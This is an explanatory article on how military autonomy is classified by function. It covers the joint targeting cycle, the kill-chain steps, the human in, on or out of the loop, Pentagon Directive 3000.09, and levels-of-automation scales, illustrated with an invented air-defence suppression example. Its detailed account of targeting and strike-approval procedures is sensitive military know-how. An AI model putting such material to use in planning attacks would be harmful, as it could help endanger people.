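# How military autonomy is classified by function, from a single shot to the command of forces

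## The decisions in a military operation, from plan to strike

Military autonomy is the ability of a weapon, vehicle or computer program to carry out part of a military task without a person directing it. *AI, Robots, and Swarms* (Ilachinski, 2017), a study for the American research organisation CNA, traces the first autonomously guided munition to a German torpedo of the Second World War that steered itself towards sound. Today the term covers systems ranging from missile-defence batteries that fire under human supervision to planning software used only in headquarters. Ilachinski found no universally accepted definition of autonomy and no agreed taxonomy. Militaries, lawyers and engineers have produced many competing classification schemes.

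Engineers have to decide which parts of a task go to the computer and which stay with the operator, and testers cannot check a machine's judgement until someone has specified what it is judging. Lawyers look for the point at which a person weighed whether the target was lawful, and after a bad strike investigators look for whoever made the decision that went wrong. Sorting systems by platform (aircraft, ship, ground vehicle, missile) gives them little help, because a single drone may land itself and fly a programmed route while a person still does all the identifying. A functional scheme sorts by the task or decision that the machine takes over. In Ilachinski's survey, some functional schemes go into detail about what a system decides, and others about how it acquires information and forms options. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the work of a task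 force advising the Pentagon, adds that the split of work between human and computer may change between phases of a mission and levels of command, so no single label fits a class of vehicles for a whole mission.

The functions come from how armed forces plan and carry out attacks, with or without autonomous machines. Suppose a joint force commander, who leads land, sea and air units from several services in one operation, needs to fly transport aircraft into a coastal region for ten days. An enemy air defence network covers the route with four fixed early-warning radars, a command post and six truck-mounted missile launchers that move every few hours. The commander wants the network suppressed, which means kept from working during the flights, whether or not the strikes destroy every part.

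### Operational planning

Operational planning means choosing a course of action and assigning forces to it, before and above the level of any single strike. American staffs follow a standard sequence, which The Lightning Press' *Joint Planning Process (JPP)*, a commercial guide, divides into seven steps. The staff initiates planning, analyzes the mission, develops several courses of action, wargames them, then compares them and recommends one. After the commander approves a course of action, the staff writes the plan or order. According to NDU Press (2017), the publishing house of the US National Defense University, the core of this sequence did not change when planners revised the doctrine that year.

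For the air defence network, the staff might offer three courses of action: hunt down every launcher, blind the network by striking its radars and command post, or send the transports by a longer route outside missile range. The commander chooses the second and assigns two fighter squadrons, a jamming squadron and a drone unit to the air component, the part of the joint force that runs air operations under its own commander. Nobody has yet chosen a target at specific coordinates, but the commander's decision already does much to determine who will come under fire, since the radar crews are now in more danger than the launcher crews.

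### The six phases of the joint targeting cycle

The joint targeting cycle is the staff process that turns a commander's objectives into approved targets, assigned forces and assessed results. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out the American version, and NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) is its close counterpart. Related doctrine has been updated since then, and some of it is not public. DefenseScoop's *US military publishes new joint warfighting doctrine* (2023) reports that in August 2023 the Joint Chiefs, the most senior officers of the US armed services, issued a new foundational volume on joint warfighting without releasing it to the public. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Air-Ground Task Force Targeting* (2025), which covers a single service, and NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) are more recent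 and public.

In phase 1 the commander states objectives and issues targeting guidance, which specifies the priorities among targets, the criteria for identifying them, the actions units may take against them, and any approval powers the commander delegates. The guidance also covers time-sensitive targets, which are dangerous or fleeting enough to justify diverting aircraft and sensors from other work. Only the joint force commander may put a target in that class. The six launchers are included because a launcher that has stopped to fire will have moved by the afternoon.

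Phase 2, target development and prioritisation, turns "the air defence network" into a list of targets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff illustrate this with an integrated air defence system, which they divide into parts such as airfields, radar sites, anti-aircraft artillery, missile sites, and command and communications. For each part, analysts ask how much the system depends on it and how easily an attack could disable it. The first answer depends partly on how long the enemy would need to repair the loss, and the second partly on spare capacity, dispersion and mobility. In the example, the command post ranks high on both counts, while the launchers are very important but very hard to disable.

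Intelligence agencies may then vet a candidate target if the commander sees a high risk that it has been misidentified. A validation board compares the target with the commander's objectives, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Valid targets go on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if particular limits apply, such as a ban on cluster munitions. Hospitals, schools and the embassies of uninvolved states go on a no-strike list, which the Joint Chiefs do not consider a target list. The components nominate targets for the coming period, and the air component normally merges the nominations into one ranked draft. That draft may hold more targets than the force can attack, so planners draw a cut line based on estimated resources. A target's place above or below the line does not settle whether it will be attacked.

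Phase 3, capabilities analysis, matches weapons to targets. Specialists work out which parts of a target are vulnerable, how much of a given weapon they would need for a given effect, whether the attack is feasible, and what else it would damage. When a strike might kill civilians, the Joint Chiefs rule out deciding "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". This rule would also apply to a commander whose software computes the estimate. If the expected damage passes a set threshold, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

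In phase 4 the component's planners pair particular squadrons, munitions and sensors with particular targets. The commander approves, amends or rejects the ranked list, and the component issues tasking orders. In phase 5 units plan their missions in detail and fly them. In phase 6, combat assessment, the staff judges whether the strikes had the intended effect and whether to recommend another strike. The Joint Chiefs don't treat the cycle as bound to a clock or rigidly sequential, so the phases may overlap. In their sample agenda, the board that coordinates targeting reviews the last 24 hours, hears the commander's guidance for the next 72, and goes over the plan for the next 24.

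### The six steps of the kill chain

The kill chain is the sequence find, fix, track, target, engage and assess (F2T2EA), which staffs apply to one target at a time. The whole chain takes place within phase 5.

In the find step, a drone's radar picks up a truck on the coast road. In the fix step, other sensors confirm that the truck is a launcher and locate it accurately enough for a weapon. In the track step, the sensors keep it in view, and if they lose it, the crew must repeat the fix step. In the target step, the operations staff checks the truck against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, clears the surrounding airspace, and compares ways of attacking. Someone then decides to attack. The order goes to a crew, which fires. Assessment at this stage is a first look at whether the missile hit. A confirmed miss may lead to a second shot.

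The cycle and the chain overlap, because the target step quickly repeats much of what phases 2 to 4 did over days. How much this step decides depends on the target. For the four radars, which have a scheduled time of attack, the kill chain only confirms or cancels earlier decisions. The six launchers are what the Joint Chiefs call on-call targets, for which planners have prepared an attack but set no time. If a previously unknown seventh launcher turns up, the whole decision to attack is made in phase 5, usually within the current 24-hour period. The same general standards of intelligence apply, but the Joint Chiefs accept that less detail may be available about such a target.

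An operation in the Sami Ghar mountains of Afghanistan in September 2003 followed the same course, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff. An American-led task force had already prioritized a target for a lethal strike, and its intelligence manager was using intercepts, informants and imagery to study the target's pattern of movement. On the night of 16 September, those sources detected the target outside a remote village. The staff assessed the likely collateral damage, and the crew of an AC-130 gunship identified the target and received clearance to engage. The strike killed eight enemy fighters. At the end of this kill chain, a drone already scheduled for that evening spotted about 25 more leaving down a narrow valley, and the fires staff used the sighting to plan further attacks.

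If the system that detects a target can also attack it, the Joint Chiefs expect find and fix to happen almost together and the approval process to shrink. They say a single platform might carry out every step through assessment. The term "armed drone" therefore describes a system's autonomy poorly, because it doesn't specify which of the six steps software performs.

NATO adds a seventh step, exploit, between engage and assess, and the allies disagree about parts of the steps they share. In a reservation that NATO (2016) printed with an earlier edition, Italy held that positive identification belongs to the fix step only in dynamic targeting, which deals with targets as they appear. The United States objected to several points in the 2021 edition, including a presumption that, in case of doubt, an object normally used for civilian purposes is not contributing to military action. It also objected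 to a requirement that a gender adviser review each target before validation, since American practice calls for intelligence, operations and legal review. An engineer writing software for the identification step would have to know whose rule to follow. One simpler description of the same process is the OODA loop of the American officer John Boyd, which has four steps: observe, orient, decide and act.

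### Twelve decisions and the people who make them

The attack on the air defence network involves a sequence of about twelve decisions. The assignments follow American doctrine, but the details of the network are invented.

| | Decision | In the example | Who makes it | Place in the process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Objective | Keep the network from working for ten days | Joint force commander, under guidance from the President and the Secretary of Defense | Planning, phase 1 |
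| 2 | Course of action | Blind the network instead of hunting every launcher | Joint force commander, on the staff's advice | Planning |
| 3 | Units | Two fighter squadrons, a jamming squadron and a drone unit go to the air component | Joint force commander, from the forces that higher command provides | Planning |
| 4 | Targeting guidance | Launchers count as time-sensitive targets | Joint force commander alone | Phase 1 |
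| 5 | Target list | Radars, command post and launchers are valid; the clinic beside the command post goes on the no-strike list | Validation board checks; joint force commander bears final responsibility | Phase 2 |
| 6 | Order of priority | Command post first, then the two northern radars | Air component drafts; joint force commander or a delegate approves | Phases 2 and 4 |
| 7 | Weapon match | Anti-radar missiles for the radars, a penetrating bomb for the command post | Weapons specialists propose; component commander assigns | Phase 3 |
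| 8 | Tasking | One squadron takes the northern radars on the first night | Component planners, under their commander | Phase 4 |
| 9 | Identification and track | The truck on the coast road is a launcher | Sensor crews and intelligence analysts | Phase 5: find, fix, track |
| 10 | Approval to engage | Attack this truck now, with this missile | Whoever holds the delegated authority, often an officer in an operations centre | Phase 5: target |
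| 11 | Release | Fire, or hold because a bus has pulled alongside | Aircrew | Phase 5: engage |
| 12 | Assessment and re-attack | The missile missed; send another | Analysts assess; the holder of the authority in row 10 decides | Phase 5: assess; phase 6 |

Eight of the twelve decisions come before any sensor has found the truck. The person in row 10 starts from all eight and, in a fast engagement, has little time to reconsider any of them. Lawyers and governments disagree about which row counts as selecting the target, and a case can be made for rows 5, 9 and 10.

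The decider in row 10 is also the hardest to name in advance. For time-sensitive targets, the Joint Chiefs of Staff favour delegating the authority to the command post that has the best information and a direct link to the crew. They also want as much coordination and decision-making as possible done beforehand, so that the officer on the scene can act on the commander's intent without asking. But if the collateral damage estimate for bombing the targeted command post shows too great a danger to the clinic next door, approval moves up past the joint force commander to Washington. The same step can thus belong to a major or a president, depending on the target and its surroundings, even when the aircraft is the same.

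### Authority over a shot and authority over forces

The table covers two kinds of authority. Engagement authority is the right to decide on an attack against a particular target, at a particular moment, with a particular weapon. Row 10 is the clearest example, and NATO added "target engagement authority" to its defined terms in 2021. Authority over forces is the right to assign units, set their tasks and priorities, and move or commit them, as in rows 2, 3 and 8. Rows 5 to 7 fall between the two. They determine what the force intends to attack and how, but no weapon is launched because of these decisions alone, as the cut line shows.

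Armed forces already have categories for both rights when the holders are human. For single shots, the broadest is the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a force may use its weapons and within what limits. In NATO operations, the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political body, approves them. Air defence units also work under a weapons control status, a shorter instruction that a commander can change by radio. For example, a friendly missile battery guarding the airfield from which the transports leave may fire under "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a formal order. Under "weapons tight" it may fire at aircraft that it has identified as hostile, and under "weapons free" at any aircraft that it has not identified as friendly. Moving from "weapons tight" to "weapons free" therefore changes the default for aircraft that the battery commander cannot identify, from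 holding fire to being allowed to fire.

The main categories of authority over forces are operational control and tactical control. In American usage, operational control is the authority to organise and employ subordinate forces, assign them tasks and objectives, and direct them as the mission requires. Tactical control is the narrower authority to direct movements and manoeuvres in detail for a task already assigned. The joint force commander might hold operational control of a fighter squadron and give the air component commander tactical control of it for the ten days. The air component commander could then send the squadron north against the radars, but could not divide its aircraft among other units.

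A commander can have the right to fire without the right to move forces, or the reverse. The battery commander under "weapons free" has wide discretion to shoot but no authority to move the battery to another airfield. A commander with tactical control of the squadron can move it within range of the command post but may still have to wait for someone in Washington to approve the bomb. A classification that records only how freely a machine may fire would put the battery near the top and leave out the commander's control of the squadron.

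Attacking a fleeting target involves both rights. To attack the seventh launcher, somebody must approve the shot and somebody must take an aircraft off another task. The Joint Chiefs of Staff include both in their description of a time-sensitive target, as one important enough for the commander to dedicate sensors and weapons to it or divert them from other targets. Component commanders normally have permission to make such changes on the day, within the joint force commander's guidance. So the officer who approves the attack on the launcher may also be calling off that night's attack on a radar, which the transports will fly past in the morning.

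## Classifying by the human's place in the loop

The most familiar way to classify military autonomy is by what a person can still do once a machine has taken over part of the job. Suppose a drone's software has found an enemy launcher. Soldiers, lawyers and engineers say an officer is in the loop if the drone needs the officer's approval to fire, on the loop if the drone can fire without approval but the officer can call off the shot, and out of the loop if the officer can do neither.

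*Between a Roomba and a Terminator* (Scharre, 2015) gives the usual definitions. With a human in the loop, a machine performs a function for some time, then stops and waits for a person before continuing. With a human on the loop, the machine performs the function by itself while a person watches and can step in if it fails. With a human out of the loop, the machine performs it by itself and nobody can step in. These definitions don't depend on how intelligent the machine is. A land mine works by a simple switch, but people are out of the loop once somebody has armed it.

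### From control engineering to weapons

The term "loop" comes from control engineering. A controller repeatedly measures what a machine is doing, compares that with what it should be doing, and sends a correction. A pilot who holds an aircraft level by hand is part of such a loop. As computers took over the quick corrections, engineers began to speak of supervisory control, in which a person gives the computer a goal, watches its progress and takes over when something goes wrong. In debates about weapons, the meaning narrowed. A person "in the loop" must approve the use of force but need not steer anything.

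*Losing Humanity*, a report that sorted robotic weapons by the human's place in the loop, brought the terms to a wider public. On its release in November 2012, Human Rights Watch (2012) called on governments to ban "fully autonomous weapons", meaning future weapons that could choose and fire on targets without human intervention. The organisation argued that such weapons would lack the human qualities that restrain killing, and that the law would deter less because it would be hard to hold anyone accountable. It was still campaigning for a treaty in 2026, by which time a United Nations expert group had drawn up "elements for an instrument" for a review conference that November (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

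### The categories in Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), better known as Directive 3000.09, came out two days after *Losing Humanity*. Its successor, the department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, according to the introduction to Scharre (2023), a commentary on the 2023 version.

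The directive sorts weapons mainly by who selects the target. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the current definition, under which a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revision dropped "human" from the 2012 phrase "human operator", though the Pentagon still means a person by "operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is a subtype that the operator watches and can override.

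A semi-autonomous weapon system can engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected, according to the Pentagon definition quoted in the Just Security article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The Pentagon's examples of a target group include a particular formation of enemy tanks or flotilla of enemy vessels. The article roughly equates semi-autonomous systems with a human in the loop and operator-supervised systems with a human on the loop.

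| Position | What the person can do | Result if the person does nothing | Closest category in the directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approve or refuse each attack | No attack | Semi-autonomous |
| On the loop | Watch, and stop an attack | The attack goes ahead | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Out of the loop | Neither | The attack goes ahead | Autonomous, without supervision |

The match is loose because the directive uses "autonomous" for what a weapon can do without a person, while "out of the loop" means that a person can no longer intervene. The operator of a homing missile may pick the target and then be unable to recall the missile, yet the directive counts the weapon as semi-autonomous. A munition that can be recalled, but that nobody is monitoring, is autonomous under the directive and hard to place in the table.

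The directive's general rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Just Security, the US Mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that this phrase is deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. Contrary to a common belief, the directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop.

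The categories determine how much scrutiny a weapon receives. A semi-autonomous weapon goes through the ordinary procurement process, while an autonomous one normally needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Some operator-supervised weapons are exempt from this approval, mainly those that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. The 2012 exemption did not allow such weapons to select humans as targets. The 2023 exemption covers only "materiel targets", meaning equipment, but it extends to weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels.

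The Pentagon may soon change these rules. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year after that. The Office of the Federal Register's *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September. It passed with no public word of a new version, and the 2023 text is still the latest known. The memorandum requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Either a human in the loop or a human on the loop would meet that standard.

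### Why the scheme has lasted

The scheme has only three positions, so commanders, ministers and journalists can all remember it. The positions describe whether anybody can stop the shot, which is what matters most when something goes wrong. Officials also don't have to judge how intelligent the software is. An inspector can check whether a firing circuit waits for an operator's command without understanding how the computer recognises a truck.

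Officials can also turn the positions into requirements that engineers can test, which would be much harder with a rule about "highly intelligent" weapons. The 2012 directive required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to ensure that, if the communications link failed, the weapon would not select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 directive requires clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and an interface that trained operators can readily understand, for example one that shows which actions they must perform and which the system will perform.

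The third column of the table may be the best argument for the scheme. If the operator is distracted, confused or unreachable, the attack goes ahead when the operator is on the loop but not when the operator is in the loop. Moving a person from one position to the other therefore changes what happens by default, much as a change from "weapons tight" to "weapons free" does for an air defence battery.

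### Three weapons in the scheme

A remotely piloted aircraft such as the American MQ-9 Reaper is the standard case of a human in the loop. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the aircraft sends its sensor data to distant operators, who assess it, decide what to do and send commands back. Keeping one aircraft on station around the clock takes a continuous high-bandwidth connection and about 200 people. In the attack on the truck-mounted launcher, people would identify the truck, approve the attack and release the missile. If the link fails, the aircraft flies a holding pattern until its fuel runs low, then returns to base.

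A warship's defensive gun in automatic mode has a human on the loop. Its radar detects an incoming missile, and its computer tracks the missile, classes it as a threat and fires, while a sailor at a console can stop the engagement. The gun doesn't wait for a command because a missile that flies at 300 metres per second and comes into view nine kilometres away will arrive in thirty seconds. The gun fits the Pentagon's exemption because it defends a crewed ship against equipment in a time-critical attack. The same gun would have a human in the loop if it were in a mode that needed a command for each engagement.

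The Harpy, an Israeli drone from the early 1990s, selects its target with no human in the loop. It is a loitering munition, which flies over an area until it finds something to hit. The Harpy detects radars by their emissions and destroys them. According to Just Security, it is arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. If the joint force commander sent one against the coastal network, people would choose the area and the type of target, and the munition would select the radar. If the enemy had just switched on a spare radar beside the clinic, nobody would be in a position to notice before the strike.

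### One weapon in several positions

These three cases are easy to sort because each description concerns a single function, the use of force. The uncrewed wingmen that the US Air Force wants to fly beside its fighters are harder to sort. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes the human flight leads as "on the loop", because the aircraft will fly, manoeuvre and manage their own sensors while a person monitors them. But the flight lead or mission commander must verify and consent to any use of weapons, which puts that person in the loop for the shot. Even the Reaper fits more than one category, because nobody steers it after its control link is lost. Scharre concluded that it is meaningless to call a machine autonomous or semi-autonomous without naming the function.

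A weapon's place in this classification also depends on how its users choose to operate it. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop. But according to Just Security, its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final decision to attack or abort, which would put the operator in the loop. A 2021 United Nations report described the possible use in Libya of the Kargu-2, a Turkish strike drone, against retreating forces without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous, but the manufacturer disputes this and says an operator fully controls its strikes. Outsiders may be unable to tell how a drone was used, because examining an identical one might show what it can do but not how its operators had set it.

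The Pentagon partly solves this problem by classifying intended modes of operation. Under the 2023 directive, a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs the senior review unless its use is exempt, so a developer can't avoid review by pointing to the more cautious mode. But the rule doesn't help anyone work out which mode a foreign army used.

### Which decision the loop contains

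The phrase "a human in the loop" can describe very different arrangements. Suppose software identifies the truck as a launcher, ranks it above the other targets and matches a missile to it, and an officer then approves the attack. The officer is in the loop at row 10 of the table of twelve decisions, but software has made or shaped the decisions in rows 6, 7 and 9. An officer who identified the truck from raw imagery and then approved the same attack would also be described as in the loop.

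The Pentagon and Scharre use "human in the loop" differently. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine that April without publishing it. The new text describes current practice as "human in the loop" systems, in which a human initiates actions, and describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Under Scharre's definition, a machine may start the process as long as it stops and waits for a person. An AI system that proposed a target and waited for approval would therefore have a human in the loop by Scharre's definition, but would fit neither of the doctrine's descriptions.

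A Pentagon official, asked about the report, said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". How reassuring this is depends on which decisions count as critical. They might include the approval of every strike, or only the approval of a plan that contains hundreds of strikes.

The directive expressly excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so it doesn't settle the matter. A program that recommended which squadron to send north, or which radars to place above the cut line, would seem to fall outside it. The loop terms could describe such a program, since a commander could approve each of its orders or only monitor them. But in practice people use the terms mainly for shots, so they are of little help in classifying authority over forces.

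### Whether there is time to intervene

A human on the loop can prevent a mistake only if they have time to notice it. Suppose the ship's computer takes ten seconds to confirm that an object is a threat, and the gun opens fire when the object is 1,500 metres away. At the speed given above, the sailor has fifteen seconds to work out that the object is really a friendly aircraft and stop the gun. If four objects approach together, the sailor has less than four seconds for each. Experiments on human supervision can measure how well people use such intervals, but even a perfect supervisor cannot check information before it arrives.

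Remote supervision also needs a working link. Air & Space Forces Magazine warns that an enemy may degrade or cut the datalinks that aircraft depend on. A drone that may attack unless its supervisor objects becomes an out-of-the-loop weapon once the enemy jams its radio, even if its commander never intended that. Designers can prevent this by making the drone hold fire when it loses contact, but then the enemy can stop it from attacking by jamming it.

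There is military pressure to reduce human supervision. Bloomberg quotes the new targeting doctrine as warning that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". If a human is on the loop because people are too slow to approve each shot, that human may also be too slow to veto one. The case for automatic fire is strongest for the ship's gun, which also gives its supervisor very little time to intervene.

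### The wider loop

Some people reply that critics define the loop too narrowly. They count decisions made before launch as human control over a strike, even if nobody watches it happen. Before anyone launched a Harpy at the coastal network, for example, a commander would have studied the network, chosen the area and time, picked a munition that attacks only radars, and considered what else might be transmitting nearby. This "wider loop" argument appears in advisory reports to the Dutch government from 2015 and 2021. Scharre makes a similar point without using the phrase. He writes that even when a weapon has no contact with its operators, people have chosen its mission and set the limits within which it operates, just as the passenger in a self-driving car chooses the destination.

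Control does begin long before the shot, and a careful planner may protect civilians better than a tired officer with fifteen seconds to object. The Pentagon's rules partly reflect this idea. In 2012 they required a weapon to complete its engagements within a time consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions, and otherwise to break off or seek more input from an operator. The 2023 version added a geographic area and other operational limits. A Harpy that may search ten square kilometres for twenty minutes is under tighter human control than one that may search a whole province for hours, though the three-position scheme classes both as out of the loop.

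But even on this account, if the planner is the only human involved, no person decides to attack this particular radar at this moment. Either the machine has the engagement authority, or the planner used it in advance for every radar that might turn up in the area. The wider loop is also too broad to classify weapons by, since somebody chose to lay every mine and fire every torpedo. To tell a well-controlled attack from a reckless one, defenders of the wider loop have to specify how narrowly the planner described the target, how large an area the weapon may search, and how much time may pass before it strikes.

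Time matters because the planner's information goes out of date. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance had spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the commander's approval to attack the formation still covers each tank the drones hunt down, or a similar tank that was never part of the formation.

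The reply also assumes that people do the planning. Scale AI, an American company, has promoted what it calls "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan and carry out multi-step actions and offer commanders courses of action. If such a system drew up the target list and proposed the search area and the hour of attack, the commander who signed the plan would be the human in the wider loop. The questions about the officer in row 10 would also apply to that commander, including how much of the work the software had already done and how long the commander had to check it.

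## Classifying by stage of the task and level of automation

An officer who approves a strike may have studied every image of the target or may have seen only a recommendation on a screen. A scale that separates these cases was developed in the 1970s for remotely controlled undersea vehicles, which search for objects and recover them with mechanical arms. Sheridan and Verplank, two engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), presented it in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and nobody knew how to build a robot that could do the work alone, so the two engineers looked for ways to give a computer part of the job. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, a later book by Sheridan, they proposed levels of automation to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not.

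### Ten levels for one decision

The original table ran to three pages. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, a critique of the scale, note that most authors reprint a condensed version. In plain words, its levels are:

| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Finds the options, chooses one and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Chooses one and acts |
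| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses among those few and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Takes the suggestion or ignores it, and acts |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Carries out its choice after a limited time for a veto | Vetoes or lets it happen |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports what it did | Learns of the action afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only if asked | May ask |
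| 9 | Acts, and reports only if it decides to | Learns what the computer passes on |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts without regard to the person | Nothing |

The human is in the loop at levels 1 to 5, on the loop at level 6 and out of the loop from level 7 up. Among officers in the loop, the scale distinguishes those who see every option from those who see a single option. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person learns after the action. This information comes too late to stop a missile, but it affects whether anyone can decide on a second shot or investigate the first.

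The condensed version also changed level 6. In the 1978 table, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it", while in the later wording the human has a restricted time to veto. The sailor with fifteen seconds to stop the ship's gun fits the later wording better.

Sheridan and Verplank built their levels from six behaviours: requesting options, getting options, selecting an action, approving it, starting it, and telling the other party about it. At level 1 the person gets the options, selects an action and starts it. At level 5 the computer does all of this but waits for the person's approval before starting. Johnson and colleagues point out that the six behaviours don't include stopping an action, although the person's whole role at level 6 depends on it.

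Sheridan and Verplank had small decisions in mind. One program from their laboratory made a mechanical arm turn a nut, tug at it, and turn it again if it resisted. Johnson and colleagues report that the title of the 1978 table limited the levels to "a single elemental decisive step". Later researchers dropped that limit and applied the scale to the whole activity of teams of people and machines. Sheridan remarked that people had taken the descriptions of the levels more seriously than expected.

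### Four stages, each with its own level

Twenty-two years later, Sheridan and two psychologists revised the approach. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divided a task into four stages: information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action implementation. In the search for the truck-mounted launcher, a sensor first collects images of the coast road. A person or machine then works out that one of the trucks is a launcher, decides whether to attack it and, if so, fires.

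Designers can automate each of the four stages to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system has a profile of four levels. For example, software might search the road without help while a person makes every decision about attacking. A single score for the whole system would not show that division of work.

Levels of automation are easy to picture at the decision stage, since the 1978 scale concerns options and choices, but they need more explanation at the earlier stages. NASA slides on automation in aviation merge the first two stages into one, "situation assessment", and give an example. At a low level of automation, a pilot's display shows all the nearby aircraft. At a high level, it shows only the one most likely to be the greatest threat. Neither display makes a decision about flying, but the second narrows what the pilot will think about. For the decision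 stage, the slides give "climb climb!!" as an example of a high level of automation.

Parasuraman and colleagues described a continuum of automation, so their model does not require ten levels at every stage. A later European taxonomy for air traffic systems, which drew on 26 automated functions in aircraft and on the ground, has five levels for each of the first two stages, six for decision selection and eight for action implementation.

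### The stages in the kill chain and in planning

The four stages fit an attack on one target fairly well, and they also fit the staff work that comes before it.

| Stage | In the kill chain | In operational planning |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Finding the truck; keeping sensors on it during fix and track | Collecting intelligence on the enemy and reports on friendly units |
| Information analysis | Identifying the truck, predicting its route, estimating the damage a strike would do nearby | Analysing the mission; wargaming each course of action |
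| Decision selection | Choosing whether to attack, and with what | Developing, comparing and approving courses of action |
| Action implementation | Releasing the weapon | Writing and issuing the orders |

The assess step of the kill chain has no row because it starts the sequence again with a new look at the target. Planning also moves back and forth between the stages. A staff develops several courses of action, which is decision selection, then returns to analysis to wargame them before comparing them. Johnson and colleagues object that the levels encourage designers to treat work as a sequence when much of it happens at the same time. For example, an analyst may still be checking the truck's identity while the operations staff clears the airspace.

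Another difficulty is that each step of the kill chain contains all four stages on a smaller scale. In the track step, a sensor collects images, software predicts where the truck will go next, somebody picks the drone that will follow it, and the drone turns. A contractor who treats tracking as the task could correctly describe the tracking software as fully automatic at all four stages, while a critic who treats the whole kill chain as the task could correctly say that it automates only a part of analysis.

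Johnson and colleagues make the same point about the vehicles in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a competition for driverless cars run by the Pentagon's research agency. Cars that could complete the course without help were fully autonomous at that task, but might have been far from autonomous at fetching groceries. Some of the losing cars could follow a road but not cope with traffic, and they would count as fully autonomous if the task were driving on an empty road. A profile therefore means little without a specified task. In *The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework*, a more recent scheme that builds on the 2000 model, designers break the job into subtasks before assigning levels to the stages of each.

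### Profiles of two weapons

Suppose the task is to attack one target, and the action is to release the weapon. The ten levels can be applied loosely to all four stages. At level 4 the computer offers a result that the person may discard, at level 5 it waits for approval, and at level 7 it does the work and shows what it has done. The scores below are rough judgements, and another analyst might place some a level higher or lower.

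| System | Information acquisition | Information analysis | Decision selection | Action implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target-recognition aid with a human shooter | 7 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Ship's gun, automatic mode | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Ship's gun, command mode | 7 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Artillery computer with a human spotter | 1 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

The recognition aid runs on the drone that watches the coast road. It points the camera by itself and shows the crew everything it films, so information acquisition is at level 7. When it finds what looks like a launcher, it labels the image, and an analyst can accept or reject the label (level 4). It offers no advice on whether to attack, and the crew releases the missile by hand.

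The gun's console displays every object the radar detects and marks those the computer has classed as threats, so the first two stages are at level 7. At the decision stage, automatic mode is level 6, because the sailor can only veto, and command mode is level 5. The modes differ only in this one level, which roughly separates an operator-supervised autonomous weapon from a semi-autonomous one under Directive 3000.09. Johnson and colleagues distinguish self-sufficiency, which is how much a machine can do without help, from self-directedness, which is its freedom from outside control. In these terms, switching modes changes only the gun's self-directedness, because the gun is equally capable in both.

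The artillery computer shows why a single score misleads. A soldier with binoculars finds and identifies the target and types in its position. The computer recommends a battery and, if the officer accepts, aims and fires the guns and reports the result. Its four levels add up to 13, as do those of the recognition aid, so both systems average 3.25, even though software does most of the identifying in the recognition aid and none of it in the artillery system. The average is also meaningless because nobody has shown that the levels are evenly spaced.

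Johnson and colleagues doubt that the levels form an order. A computer that only gets the options may hold more power than the person who chooses among them, if it can filter the options and the person has no other way of knowing what they were. Suppose the makers of the recognition aid change it to show the crew only the trucks it has classed as launchers. Information analysis rises to about level 9, while decision selection stays at level 1. The crew would seem to have complete control to anyone who looked only at the decision stage, but they could no longer notice a launcher that the software had missed, or a bus behind the truck it had found.

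### Choosing the levels

Parasuraman and colleagues meant their model to help designers choose levels of automation as well as describe them. Their first criterion is how a given level at a given stage affects the performance of the people who work with the machine. In *Designing automation for human use*, put online in 2010, Parasuraman considers four areas of human performance: mental workload, situation awareness (knowing what is going on), complacency and loss of skill.

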